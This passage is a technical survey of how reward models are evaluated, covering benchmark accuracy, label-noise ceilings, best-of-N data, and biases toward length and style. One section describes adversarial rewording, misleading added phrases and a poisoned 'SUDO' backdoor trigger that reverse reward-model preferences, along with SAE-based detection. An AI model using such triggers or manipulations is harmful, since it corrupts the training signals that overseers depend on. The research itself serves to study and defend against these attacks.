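The Chat section mostly pairs a response from a strong language model with one from a weaker model, such as GPT-4 Turbo and the seven-billion-parameter Alpaca. In much of Chat Hard, the rejected response looks good but answers a slightly different prompt. The Safety section pairs refusals with harmful answers to dangerous requests. It also includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, for which the refusal is the worse response. The Reasoning section pairs correct solutions and working code with faulty ones.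 ArmoRM, the best open model in the paper's comparison, scored 96.9% on Chat, 76.8% on Chat Hard, 92.2% on Safety and 97.3% on Reasoning.

Scores this high left RewardBench little room to distinguish the best models. Frick and colleagues found that, among top models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies when used for training. Malik and colleagues report that leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2. Much of the drop comes from having to pick one correct response out of four. If rewards are normally distributed, a model that ranks a correct response above a single incorrect one 90% of the time will rank it above all three incorrect ones about 78% of the time.

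The rest of the drop probably comes from harder and less familiar material. About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are previously unpublished questions from real users, whereas RewardBench reused prompts from well-known tests. Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models, and these models' scores on the two benchmarks were more closely related than those of other developers' models. They suggest that some developers had, in effect, optimised for the first benchmark.

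The next table gives the best results in their 2025 comparison. It lists reward models separately from judges, which are general language models and other systems that generate a verdict. Random guessing scores 25% in every category except Ties, where the score depends on the number of correct and incorrect answers.

| Category | What is wrong with the incorrect responses | Best reward model | Best judge |
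|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | False statements | 84.6 | 87.2 |
| Precise instructions | Breaking a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | Wrong answer | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | Complying or refusing when it should not | 96.9 | 91.3 |
| Focus | Off-topic or unresponsive | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Ties | Wrong answer to a question with several right ones | 88.9 | 90.6 |
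| Average of the best single model | | 84.1 | 82.1 |

Under the same assumption of normally distributed rewards, the score of 66.3 for precise instructions corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of about 83%, so it is better than it looks. The difference between reward models and judges is largest in mathematics, probably because Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best judge there, can work through a problem before deciding, while a reward model has to produce its number in a single pass.

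On such tests, accuracy depends heavily on the underlying language model's abilities. Reward models that Malik and colleagues built on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model did better on mathematics than those built on Llama models ten times larger. In other categories the training data mattered more. One preference dataset improved accuracy on factuality, and another improved it on focus and safety.

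A test with verified labels can still be easy. In RewardBench's Chat section, a reward model can do well by recognising which response came from the stronger language model. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) made this harder by having GPT-4o write both responses for most of their roughly 1,300 prompts. They produced the incorrect responses by prompting it to insert factual errors, or by sampling many solutions and keeping one that failed a check. One pair of responses explains Schrödinger's cat in the same words, except that the correct response says "quantum superposition" and the incorrect one says "quantum entanglement". One reward model scored them 4.48 and 4.47.

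RM-Bench includes each preferred and rejected response in three styles, which gives nine comparisons per prompt. Random guessing would score 50%. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the best models of 2024, averaged 70.1%, and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which has more than 40 times as many parameters, averaged 69.5%. Part of the difficulty comes from the differences in style.

Frick and colleagues also compare correct and incorrect answers from the same language model, but they use errors that the model made naturally. The best reward model in their test, Athene-RM-70B, had an average accuracy of 69%, ranging from 79% on competition mathematics to 59% on graduate-level science questions. ArmoRM scored 61%, compared with 89% overall on RewardBench. Guessing gives 50% on both tests. Frick and colleagues labelled the answers with automatic checks, so ArmoRM's lower score on their test reflects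 harder pairs, not disagreement between raters.

### The label ceiling

RewardBench also has a supplementary section with test sets from older human preference data, including HH-RLHF and OpenAI's summaries. None of the 20 highest-ranked open models in the 2024 paper scored above 75.3% on this section, and models of very different ability scored almost the same.

| Reward model | Chat Hard | Reasoning | Older human labels |
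|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 76.8% | 97.3% | 74.3% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 65.1% | 86.4% | 74.9% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 58.1% | 77.0% | 75.3% |
| Reward-model-Mistral-7B-instruct | 50.7% | 73.9% | 74.3% |

This is what we would expect if the labels, rather than the models, limited accuracy, although similar training data could also produce similar scores. Lambert and colleagues write that disagreement between raters limits accuracy to 60% to 70% for HH-RLHF and the summaries. That range is close to the rate at which two raters agree, but the limit can be considerably higher than the agreement rate, because a model can predict the majority view, while a second rater's choices also reflect their own errors and tastes.

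The relation between the two is easy to derive. For a given pair, let m be the share of raters who prefer the more popular response, so m lies between 0.5 and 1. A model that doesn't know who the rater is can't do better than favour the popular response, which matches a random rater with probability m. Two random raters agree if both choose the popular response or both choose the other one, which has probability m² + (1 − m)². Now let t = 2m − 1 be the majority's lead, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous choice. Then

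best accuracy on the pair = (1 + t) / 2

agreement on the pair = (1 + t²) / 2

Let a be the average agreement over all pairs and C the label ceiling, the average of the best accuracies. The two equations become

mean(t²) = 2a − 1

C = (1 + mean(t)) / 2

Because t lies between 0 and 1, t² is never larger than t, so mean(t) is at least 2a − 1 and C is at least a. The average of t also can't exceed the square root of the average of t². Together these give

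a ≤ C ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

For an agreement rate of 73%, the ceiling is between 73% and 84%.

The ceiling on accuracy is lowest when raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. If 46% of pairs are unanimous and 54% are evenly split, two raters agree on all of the unanimous pairs and half of the others, or 73% overall. The best possible model is also 73% accurate, because no model can do better than chance on the evenly split pairs. This pattern would arise if many pairs contained two equally good responses.

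The ceiling is highest when every pair has the same split, in this case 84 to 16. That would happen if all raters had the same standard but each had a 16% chance of misjudging any given pair. A model that had learned the standard would match a single rater 84% of the time and the majority of a large group every time. The same split would appear if 16% of raters consistently preferred the opposite of what the others did. A model given the rater's identity could then beat the ceiling.

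Disagreement among raters also limits how large the reward gap should be. The correct gap is about 1.66 when raters split 84 to 16 and zero when they split evenly, so a good reward model should produce small gaps on pairs they disagree on.

Stiennon and colleagues published enough repeated ratings to estimate the accuracy ceiling for their summaries. For three sets of pairs, they measured how often a labeler agreed with another labeler, with the majority of a group of other labelers, and with the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model. These agreement rates imply the range of possible ceilings in the table.

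| Model that wrote both summaries | Two labelers | Possible ceiling | Labeler and majority of others | Labeler and reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, before reinforcement learning | 68.6% | 69–80% | 74.4% | 70.8% |
| 6.7B, before reinforcement learning | 70.8% | 71–82% | 73.1% | 69.7% |
| 6.7B, after reinforcement learning | 60.4% | 60–73% | 66.0% | 62.3% |

The majority vote of a few labelers can be used to predict another labeler's choice, so the true ceiling must be at least as high as that vote's accuracy, apart from sampling error. In the first row, the ceiling is therefore about 74% or higher, so the reward model could probably have been at least a few percentage points more accurate.

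The majority's accuracy also helps distinguish the two patterns. If every pair in the first row had the same split, the majority of three labelers should match a fourth 74.4% of the time. If the pairs were a mixture of unanimous choices and coin tosses, the figure should be 68.6%, no better than a single labeler. The measured value of 74.4% fits the first pattern, although its standard error is 2 points and some groups had more than three members. In the second row, the expected figures are 76.9% and 70.8% respectively, and the measured value is between them, at 73.1%. The third row has too few repeated ratings to distinguish the patterns.

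Two other results suggest that much of the disagreement about summaries came from error rather than differences in taste. Taking the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. When the researchers discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%, though discussion also puts pressure on people to conform.

Later reward models have exceeded the human agreement rates. The helpfulness model in *Llama 2* was 75.5% accurate on OpenAI's summary comparisons, where two labelers agree about 72% of the time. It scored 72.0% on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, and Meta's safety model scored 74.7% on the harmlessness part. If two of Anthropic's crowdworkers agree about as often as a crowdworker and a researcher do, which is 63% of the time, the ceiling on HH-RLHF is between 63% and 75%. Meta's models would then be close to the top of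 that range. The assumption is uncertain because the researchers may have had different standards from the crowdworkers.

### Telling a poor model from noisy labels

A reward model with 70% accuracy against single labels may therefore be as accurate as the labels allow, or it may be making many avoidable mistakes. Suppose that raters are unanimous on 40% of pairs and evenly split on the other 60%. The ceiling on accuracy is then 70%, and a model that reaches it chooses the preferred response in every unanimous pair. If raters instead split 90 to 10 on every pair, the ceiling is 90%, and a model with 70% accuracy agrees with the majority on only 75% of pairs.

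Single labels can't distinguish these two cases, but repeated ratings can. If five people rate each pair, all five agree on 44% of pairs in the first case, including a few where opinion is evenly split and the raters agreed by chance. The model is right on 96% of these unanimous pairs. In the second case, all five agree on 59% of pairs, and the model is right on about 75% of them. Low accuracy on unanimous pairs therefore suggests that disagreements between the model and single labels come from the model's errors, while high accuracy suggests they come from noise in the labels.

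This test requires rating only a sample of the dataset again. In the example, 200 pairs with five ratings each would yield about 90 unanimous pairs in the first case and 120 in the second, enough to distinguish 96% from 75%. The ratings have to be independent, since raters who discuss a pair will agree more often. The raters should also come from the same population as those who made the original labels. If experts replace crowdworkers, the model may be wrong by the experts' standard even if it has learned the crowdworkers' standard perfectly.

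Noisy labels limit a model's measured accuracy more than they limit what it can learn. Random errors in different pairs partly cancel out during training, as they do in a majority vote. Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward models got worse when they removed comparisons in which labelers had low confidence, or left out labelers with poor agreement. Systematic errors, such as Anthropic's workers preferring answers with broken links, don't cancel out, and repeated ratings by the same kind of people won't reveal them.

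### How the choice of pairs sets their difficulty

The same reward model can have high or low accuracy depending on how researchers sample the responses it compares. After reinforcement learning, OpenAI's summaries were better and more alike, and both labelers and the reward model judged them less consistently, as the third row of the table on summaries shows. Bai and colleagues also found that accuracy falls when both responses have high rewards. They point out that good responses are harder to tell apart, rarer in the training data and closer together in reward.

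Best-of-N sampling is a common way to make pairs easier to rank. A language model writes N responses to a prompt, a rater or another reward model picks the best, and the rejected response is either the worst or a random one of the rest. If we rank all the responses the language model could write by quality, the best and worst of N samples are on average 33 percentile points apart when N = 2 (an ordinary comparison of two random responses), 60 when N = 4, and 88 when N = 16. Reward models will therefore be much more accurate on a test set that pairs the best of 16 with the worst than on one that pairs two random responses.

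The choice of N also changes the reward that a model learns. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work this out for a simplified case in which the rejected response is a fresh random sample. Let F(y) be the share of the language model's responses that are no better than y. If no single response is common, y is the best of N with a probability roughly proportional to p(y) · F(y)^(N−1), where p(y) is the chance of sampling it once. The reward is the logarithm of how much more common y is among chosen than among rejected responses, so

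r(y) ≈ (N − 1) · log F(y) + constant

With N = 2, two responses at the 90th and 60th percentiles have a reward gap of log(0.9 / 0.6), or about 0.41, which corresponds to a 60% chance that the better one wins. With N = 16, the same two responses have a gap of 6.1, which corresponds to near certainty. In the usual versions of best-of-N, where the chosen response always beats the rejected one, the ideal gap is infinite, and only something like a limit on the weights stops it from growing.

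Larger gaps make learning easier because a small error in the estimated rewards is less likely to reverse the order of two responses. But a large N also narrows the range of comparisons. The chosen response is nearly always excellent, so the data contain few comparisons between two mediocre responses. The paper measures this loss with a quantity called connectivity:

connectivity = the smallest possible value of E_train[(Δ_f − Δ_g)²] / E_test[(Δ_f − Δ_g)²]

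Here f and g are any two reward functions the network could learn, Δ_f and Δ_g are their gaps on a pair, and the averages run over the training and test pairs. If connectivity is low, two reward functions can disagree strongly on the test pairs while being nearly identical on the training pairs, so we can't tell from training which is right. Gaps grow in proportion to N, but connectivity can shrink exponentially with N.

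Which effect is stronger depends on the number of labels. In an experiment with artificial data, a large N gave better accuracy when there were few pairs, but with 131,072 pairs, N = 2 was up to 10 points more accurate than N = 8. On real prompts, Pukdee and colleagues found that a large N also helped when there were few pairs, but its advantage disappeared as the number of pairs grew, and it never reduced accuracy. Training on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs with N = 2, but required twice as many generated responses.

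Accuracy also depends on the quality of the sampled responses. The gap between two responses grows with the share of samples that fall between them in quality, so sampling more responses from the range where distinctions matter widens the gaps there. For a safety dataset, adding low-scoring responses improved accuracy on new pairs, while adding high-scoring ones lowered it substantially. Adding high-scoring responses also lowered accuracy for school mathematics, because the useful distinction was between correct solutions and plausible wrong ones.

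In the experiments on real prompts, another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, supplied all the labels, so they never contradicted each other. A large N should have a further advantage with human raters, who agree more often when two responses are far apart, but these experiments couldn't measure it.

In an earlier paper, Pukdee and colleagues compared four existing datasets: HH-RLHF; PKU-SafeRLHF, which concentrates on harmful responses; SHP, which uses votes on Reddit comments; and UltraFeedback, which covers general instructions. They took 10,000 pairs from each and trained a linear head on top of a frozen Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model. They used the same test for all four datasets, made up of UltraFeedback pairs labeled by the Skywork model.

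| Training data | Average gap (margin) | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest gaps but leads to better accuracy than HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which the paper attributes to SHP's higher connectivity with the test pairs. UltraFeedback leads to the best accuracy, with lower connectivity than SHP but larger gaps. The explanation is plausible, since the two safety datasets cover few of the distinctions that matter for general instructions, but four datasets are too few to establish it. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity but slightly higher accuracy. The datasets also differ in how consistent their labels are, which neither measure captures directly.

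The gaps in this table don't mean that the raters were sure of their choices. A gap of 10 corresponds to odds of about 22,000 to 1, which raters who agree 63% of the time could not justify. The model trained on HH-RLHF still ranks 74% of the test pairs correctly, even though they come from another dataset.

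## How much separation comes from surface cues

Chosen responses differ from rejected ones in more than quality. For example, they tend to be longer, so a reward model that gives longer responses higher scores will rank many pairs correctly regardless of content. Formatting and stock phrases can also help a model separate the pairs. If much of a model's accuracy comes from such surface cues, an analysis of its features will mostly explain how it detects those cues.

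### How a cue becomes part of the reward

Suppose the longer response is the chosen one in 60% of training pairs, and the network can't yet detect anything else that matters. While the reward gap is zero, every pair has the same influence on the weights, so for every 60 pairs that raise the reward for length, 40 lower it. These effects balance once the longer response's reward is higher by log(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41, at which point the model predicts a 60% chance that the longer response is chosen. The average loss has fallen only from 0.693 to 0.673, but the network ranks the longer response first in every pair, even though it was chosen in only 60% of them.

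Length keeps this weight only while the network has no better way to predict raters' choices. If raters preferred longer responses because these contained more correct facts, the network will use length as a substitute unless it learns to recognise correct facts, in which case it will shift weight from length to facts.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) saw signs of this in *A Long Way to Go*, where they tracked the reward gap of each training pair over several passes through the data. Most gaps stayed close to zero. The chosen response was usually longer in pairs with a large positive gap and shorter in pairs with a large negative gap. The models were therefore confident mainly when they favored the longer response, even when it was the rejected one.

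Held-out pairs from the same source can't reveal that a reward model relies on a surface cue, because the cue predicts their labels just as well. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) found an extreme case in RewardBench's mathematics pairs. Every correct solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, and every incorrect one puts it under the heading "# Answer", so a model could score 100% by looking for the box. When the researchers swapped the two formats and left the mathematics alone, accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%. The model that scored 73% did not rely on the format alone, or it would have misranked nearly every swapped pair.

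### How much of the reward gain was length

Singhal and colleagues also measured how much length contributes to the increase in reward when a policy trains on a reward model. They used three datasets: WebGPT (human comparisons of long answers to questions), Stack (technical answers ranked by upvotes), and RLCD (automatically labelled conversations). Training raised the reward on all three but also made the answers longer. On WebGPT, the average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens.

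To separate the two effects, the researchers grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared rewards before and after training within each group. The average gain within groups is the part of the reward increase that length doesn't explain.

| Dataset | Total reward gain | Gain at equal length | Share not explained by length | Same share with a stronger penalty for drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
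| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% | 15% |
| Stack | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% | 57% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% | 19% |

The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because the answers became so much longer that few groups contained answers from both before and after training. A stronger drift penalty kept the lengths closer together and gave 15%, which is probably more reliable. Stack's answers were close to the length limit from the start, which left less to gain from length.

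The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on length. On WebGPT, simulated raters preferred the resulting answers to those of the untrained policy 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the learned reward. On RLCD, the figures were 64% for the length formula and 63% for the learned reward. The simulated raters were language models, which may favour length. That can't fully explain these results, because picking the longest of eight answers from the untrained policy won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD.

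Reward models can be biased towards either long or short answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, each with an incorrect answer, a correct answer of about 170 words and a padded correct answer of about 480 words. An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance at ranking the ordinary correct answers above the incorrect ones, but it often ranked the padded answers above them. Several newer models favoured shorter answers and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The researchers attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length.

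Even so, one of the newer models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, tended to give higher rewards to longer responses on RewardBench 2, with a rank correlation of 0.27 (0.61 for the DeBERTa model). A single correlation can thus hide a penalty for length on one kind of task. *PIKA* (2025) concludes that length is not the dominant factor in its reward-model preferences because the longest of five responses won on only 30.8% of prompts. That is still above the 20% expected by chance, so length, or something correlated with it, had some influence.

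Fein and colleagues also deleted a length direction from the models' activations before the reward head. They computed it by subtracting the average final hidden state of concise answers from that of padded ones. The correlation between the DeBERTa model's scores and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07, while the five models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. Little of their accuracy on that benchmark seems to depend on this direction, although some models may represent length along several directions. Correcting for one cue can make others more important. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that penalising length is most likely to redirect training towards agreement with the user and expressions of confidence.

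### When style favours the wrong answer

RM-Bench tests what happens when style and correctness conflict. Liu and colleagues start with detailed Markdown answers, have GPT-4o remove the formatting to get plain versions, and then have it summarise those to get concise ones. In the chat section, the three versions of a correct answer average 423, 351 and 40 tokens. "Easy" accuracy covers comparisons in which the correct answer has the more elaborate style, "Normal" those in which the styles match, and "Hard" those in which the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style.

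These three figures allow a rough comparison of how much style and correctness matter. Assume that reward gaps are normally distributed with equal spread, that correctness raises the standardised gap by d, and that a style advantage raises it by s. The three accuracies are then Φ(d + s), Φ(d) and Φ(d − s), which gives

s / d = ( Φ⁻¹(Easy) − Φ⁻¹(Hard) ) / ( 2 · Φ⁻¹(Normal) )

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Style relative to correctness (s / d) |
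|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 0.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 0.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 0.1 |

A more elaborate style raised the 2024 model's score about as much as being correct did. Its Hard accuracy was only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code, which would be expected if the model relies on style when it can't recognise errors. A few models did better on Hard than on Easy. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, for example, scored 69.4% on Hard and 57.5% on Easy.

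The later rows come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which trained its models on 26 million curated pairs and added corrected pairs for the model in the last row. Style matters much less in the best of these models, mainly because they are far better at recognising errors. The small Qwen model had the same kind of training data but still depends heavily on style.

Changing the training data can also reduce the influence of style without improving the detection of errors. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) estimated how giving each training pair more weight would change a reward model's loss on the Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons. They then reweighted the pairs to make the model worse on Easy and better on Hard, and retrained it. Hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while Easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6% and Normal accuracy from 70.6% to 69.1%. By the formula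 above, style went from 1.2 times as important as correctness to about half as important. The overall average barely changed, so a benchmark that reports only an average would not show the difference between the two models.

### What rewording does to the ranking

Another approach is to change the wording of a pair in ways that should not change the ranking. *reWordBench* applies 28 such changes to RewardBench. Some are fixed templates, such as putting ten quotation marks around the prompt and each response. Others imitate natural variation, such as paraphrases and typos, and some are specific to code, mathematics or safety. Wu and colleagues tested ten leading models, and all lost accuracy, in many cases falling below 50%. The classifier that was most accurate on the original pairs was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 changes.

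Some drops in accuracy have causes other than surface cues. One change encodes the prompt by shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet, and a model may fail because it can't decode the question. Another adds "# bad" after every line of the correct code and "# good" after every line of the faulty code, which tests whether misleading comments affect a model's scores. Paraphrasing is the fairest test of how much wording matters. It lowered accuracy by 5 to 12 points, depending on the section of RewardBench, for a reward model that the researchers trained themselves.

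They then trained a second model with a penalty whenever a response and its paraphrase got different rewards. On Chat Hard, the changes lowered the first model's accuracy by 16.6 points on average, and the second model's by 8.7. The second model was less accurate on the original pairs (66.4% instead of 70.6%) but more accurate on the altered ones (57.7% instead of 54.1%). When each model picked the best of 64 answers or selected answers for training, a language model acting as judge preferred the second model's results in up to 59% of comparisons.

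*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, searches for changes that reverse a model's preference. It uses three kinds:

- **Paraphrases.** The method finds the five tokens in each response with the most influence on the reward and has GPT-4o reword them. It repeats this up to 15 times, stopping once the preference reverses.
- **Added phrases.** The chosen response gets a warning, such as "This response may be harmful or misleading", and the rejected response gets an endorsement. The method tries up to five pairs of phrases.
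- **Backdoor triggers.** The word "SUDO" goes into the prompt of a model that someone has deliberately trained on poisoned data to reverse its preferences when it sees this word.

The paper then tries to detect and undo the reversals with an SAE trained on the reward model's layer 12 activations. For each pair, it averages each SAE feature over each response, takes the absolute difference between the two averages, and trains a small classifier on these differences to recognise altered pairs. A second classifier does the same with the raw activations. The paper tries two methods to undo the reversals. "Steering" suppresses the 200 features that the changes activate most, and "correction" learns a weight for every feature and adds the weighted sum to the reward.

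The table gives results on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. The first two rows are for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and the last is for the poisoned model.

| Change | Correct preferences reversed | Detection from raw activations | Detection from SAE features | Reversals undone by steering | Reversals undone by correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 41.0% | 50.9% | 94.6% | 29.5% | 20.5% |
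| Added phrases | 36.0% | 68.9% | 93.9% | 25.2% | 81.3% |
| Backdoor trigger | 92.5% | 54.3% | 92.7% | 95.1% | 21.3% |

The Skywork model ranked only 61.9% of the original pairs correctly, and the search for reversals started from those pairs. Many probably had small score gaps that almost any change could reverse, and the method kept rewording until one did. The paper doesn't report how often the same procedure would turn a wrong preference into a right one. The 41% reversal rate therefore shows how easily an adversary can reverse this model's preferences, but it is weak evidence of how often ordinary rewording would. Some reversals from added phrases may also be justified, since a rater might reasonably mark down an answer that ends by warning that it is misleading.

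The SAE's advantage in detection is large, but some of it comes from a surface cue in the experiment. When Claude instead of GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, the SAE classifier's detection fell from 94.6% to 72.5%, so it had partly learned GPT-4o's style. It still did better than the classifier on raw activations, which scored 53.5%. One likely reason is that an SAE feature can be strongly active on a few tokens and zero elsewhere, and averaging over the response preserves that signal better than it preserves a small shift in raw activations.

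Neither remedy works well for paraphrases. Steering undid 29.5% of the reversals but caused the model to misrank 14.2% of the unaltered pairs it had ranked correctly. Correction caused misrankings in only 6.2% of those pairs but undid fewer reversals. Correction works much better on added phrases, restoring 68.7% of the preferences even when the phrases were new to it. Problems caused by a few recognisable tokens seem much easier to repair than a general sensitivity to wording.

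### Comparing the model with a cue-only baseline

To find out how far surface cues alone could take a reward model, one can train a classifier that sees nothing else. Each response gets a score that is a weighted sum of its cues:

s(y) = β₁ · (number of characters) + β₂ · (number of bold markers) + …

The cue weights come from fitting the Bradley–Terry loss to the same training pairs as the reward model, and both models are tested on the same held-out pairs. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists useful cues: length in characters, paragraph breaks, bold markers, exclamation marks and the share of the response's tokens that also occur in the prompt. Stock phrases and web links are other possible cues. A separate classifier can use the count of every word, but its accuracy is harder to interpret because words such as "cannot" may indicate a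 refusal, which is content rather than style.

The table compares Singhal and colleagues' reward models with the simplest baseline, which always picks the longer response. The numbers in brackets are the average correlation between reward and length among eight answers to the same prompt.

| Dataset | Always picking the longer response | Standard reward model | Trained on length-balanced pairs | Trained with mismatched answers added |
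|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% (0.72) | 52.6% (−0.13) | 62.5% (0.35) |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70.0% (0.55) | 61.9% (−0.09) | 72.6% (0.37) |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80.0% (0.67) | 73.1% (0.62) | 80.0% (0.43) |

For the fourth column, the researchers discarded pairs until the chosen response was longer as often as it was shorter. The WebGPT model then did little better than guessing, although the smaller training set may have contributed. For the last column, they added pairs in which the rejected response answers a different prompt. On WebGPT, this halved the correlation with length but slightly raised accuracy. The models trained with and without these added pairs are therefore about equally far above the baseline, although the one trained without them depends much more on length.

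This is why subtracting the baseline doesn't show how much of a reward model's accuracy comes from something other than surface cues. Suppose a reward model ranks 70% of 1,000 pairs correctly, and always picking the longer response gets 62%. The preferred response is then longer in 620 pairs and shorter in 380. The table shows three reward models that fit these figures.

| Correct when the chosen response is longer | Correct when it is shorter | Overall accuracy | Accuracy if both kinds were equally common |
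|---|---|---|---|
| 620 of 620 (100%) | 80 of 380 (21%) | 70% | 61% |
| 434 of 620 (70%) | 266 of 380 (70%) | 70% | 70% |
| 320 of 620 (52%) | 380 of 380 (100%) | 70% | 76% |

The first model picks the longer response in 920 pairs, and the third picks the shorter one in 680. Subtracting the baseline's accuracy from each model's gives 8 points for all three, so the result doesn't show how much each model relies on length. Dividing the baseline's 12 points above chance by each model's 20 has the same problem, since it would attribute 60% of every model's success to length.

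Subtraction also fails because accuracies aren't additive. Suppose a model optimally combines length with an independent signal of quality, and both are normally distributed. The square of the model's standardised gap is then the sum of the squares of the gaps for length and quality. The model's accuracy of 70% corresponds to a gap of 0.52, and length's accuracy of 62% to a gap of 0.31, which leaves √(0.52² − 0.31²), or about 0.43, for quality. Quality alone would therefore be right on about 66% of pairs, whereas adding the 8-point difference to chance gives only 58%. Subtraction gives a lower figure because both signals point to the same response on many pairs, where either one would have been enough.

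The rows of the table suggest a better measure: accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is preferred minus accuracy on pairs where the shorter one is. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), a study of models that judge answers about images, uses this measure. The three models above would score +79, 0 and −48 points. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) instead fits a curve that predicts the outcome of each comparison from the difference in length, and uses it to estimate accuracy at equal length. On a test of moral judgment, every model favoured longer responses, but accuracy at equal length was within 3 points of raw accuracy. A third option is to add the reward gap to the cue-only classifier. If this lowers the log loss on new pairs, the reward contains information about the raters' choices that the cues don't.

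None of these measures proves that a model responds to length itself. A model that rewards correct facts will also score longer responses higher if they contain more of them. Only changing the length while keeping the content fixed can separate the effect of length from that of content.

### When a cue is part of what raters want

A surface cue may be a legitimate reason to prefer a response. A longer answer may explain more, and headings can make it easier to use. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that length may be a proper goal when it reflects more information. If raters want detail, a reward model that ignored it would model their preferences less accurately, and a high score for the cue-only baseline would partly reflect what raters value.

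The most direct evidence would come from showing raters two versions of the same answer that differ only in one cue, such as length. If 60% prefer the longer version, the reward gap should be about 0.41. A gap of zero would mean that length doesn't affect the reward even though raters want it, while a gap of 2 would mean that the model gives length about five times the weight that raters do. Statistics on existing votes can't replace this experiment, because the longer answers may also be better in other ways.

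Raters may like formatting without wanting it to make up for a false statement, so low Hard accuracy on RM-Bench is a fault even if the preference for formatting is genuine. Fein and colleagues use a similar standard. They accept that rewards may depend on length, as long as padding doesn't decide between a right answer and a wrong one. Where no answer is simply wrong, researchers could ask raters to compare the responses again with time to check them. If the raters no longer prefer the longer response, they were only using length as a shortcut for judging quality.

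*BiasReducer* (2026) provides another test by collecting Chatbot Arena votes in which the voter preferred the shorter response, even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that has only learned to reward length and formatting will get nearly all of these votes wrong, whereas one that has learned why people value detail should get many of them right.

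## Splitting a reward into the contributions of layers and features

Changing a text and measuring how the reward changes shows which properties of the text matter, but not which parts of the network respond to them. To find those parts, researchers rely on the linear head, which means that any way of writing the final hidden state as a sum also gives the reward as a sum.

### The reward as a sum over layers

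A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current reward models, builds its hidden state by addition. Each token starts with an embedding, a list of numbers that depends only on the token itself. Every layer then adds two vectors. One comes from the attention sublayer, which gathers information from earlier tokens, and the other from the feed-forward sublayer, or MLP, which processes each token separately. At the final token, the hidden state is therefore

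h = embedding + Σ ( attn_l + mlp_l )

where the sum runs over the layers l. Multiplying by the head's weights w and adding the constant b gives

r = w · embedding + Σ ( w · attn_l + w · mlp_l ) + b

A model with 32 layers has 65 such contributions, all in the same units as the reward. Adding only the terms up to layer 20, for instance, gives the reward that the head would assign if the remaining layers added nothing. Nadaf calls this running total the Reward Lens.

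The equation leaves out the normalisation that most models apply to the hidden state before it reaches the head. Llama models divide the hidden state by its overall size s, so each contribution must also be divided by s, which differs between responses. For example, an attention sublayer might add the same vector to the chosen and the rejected response, contributing 4 before normalisation, while s is 2.0 for the chosen response and 2.5 for the rejected one. Its contributions are then 2.0 and 1.6, so it seems to account for 0.4 of the reward gap even though it added the same vector both times. Nadaf's library, reward-lens, ignores the normalisation when it computes contributions, which keeps the algebra simple but makes the sum only approximate.

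### The reward as a sum over features

Sublayers are large and do many things at once, so a more informative split uses features. An SAE trained on the final hidden state rewrites it as a sum of feature directions d_i with strengths f_i, a constant vector c and an error ε, which is whatever the features fail to reproduce:

h = Σ f_i d_i + c + ε

Multiplying by w again gives

r = Σ f_i (w · d_i) + w · c + w · ε + b

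The number w · d_i is the feature's alignment with the reward direction. It is the same for every text, and computing it doesn't require running the model. A feature's contribution to a response's reward is the feature's strength on that response times its alignment.

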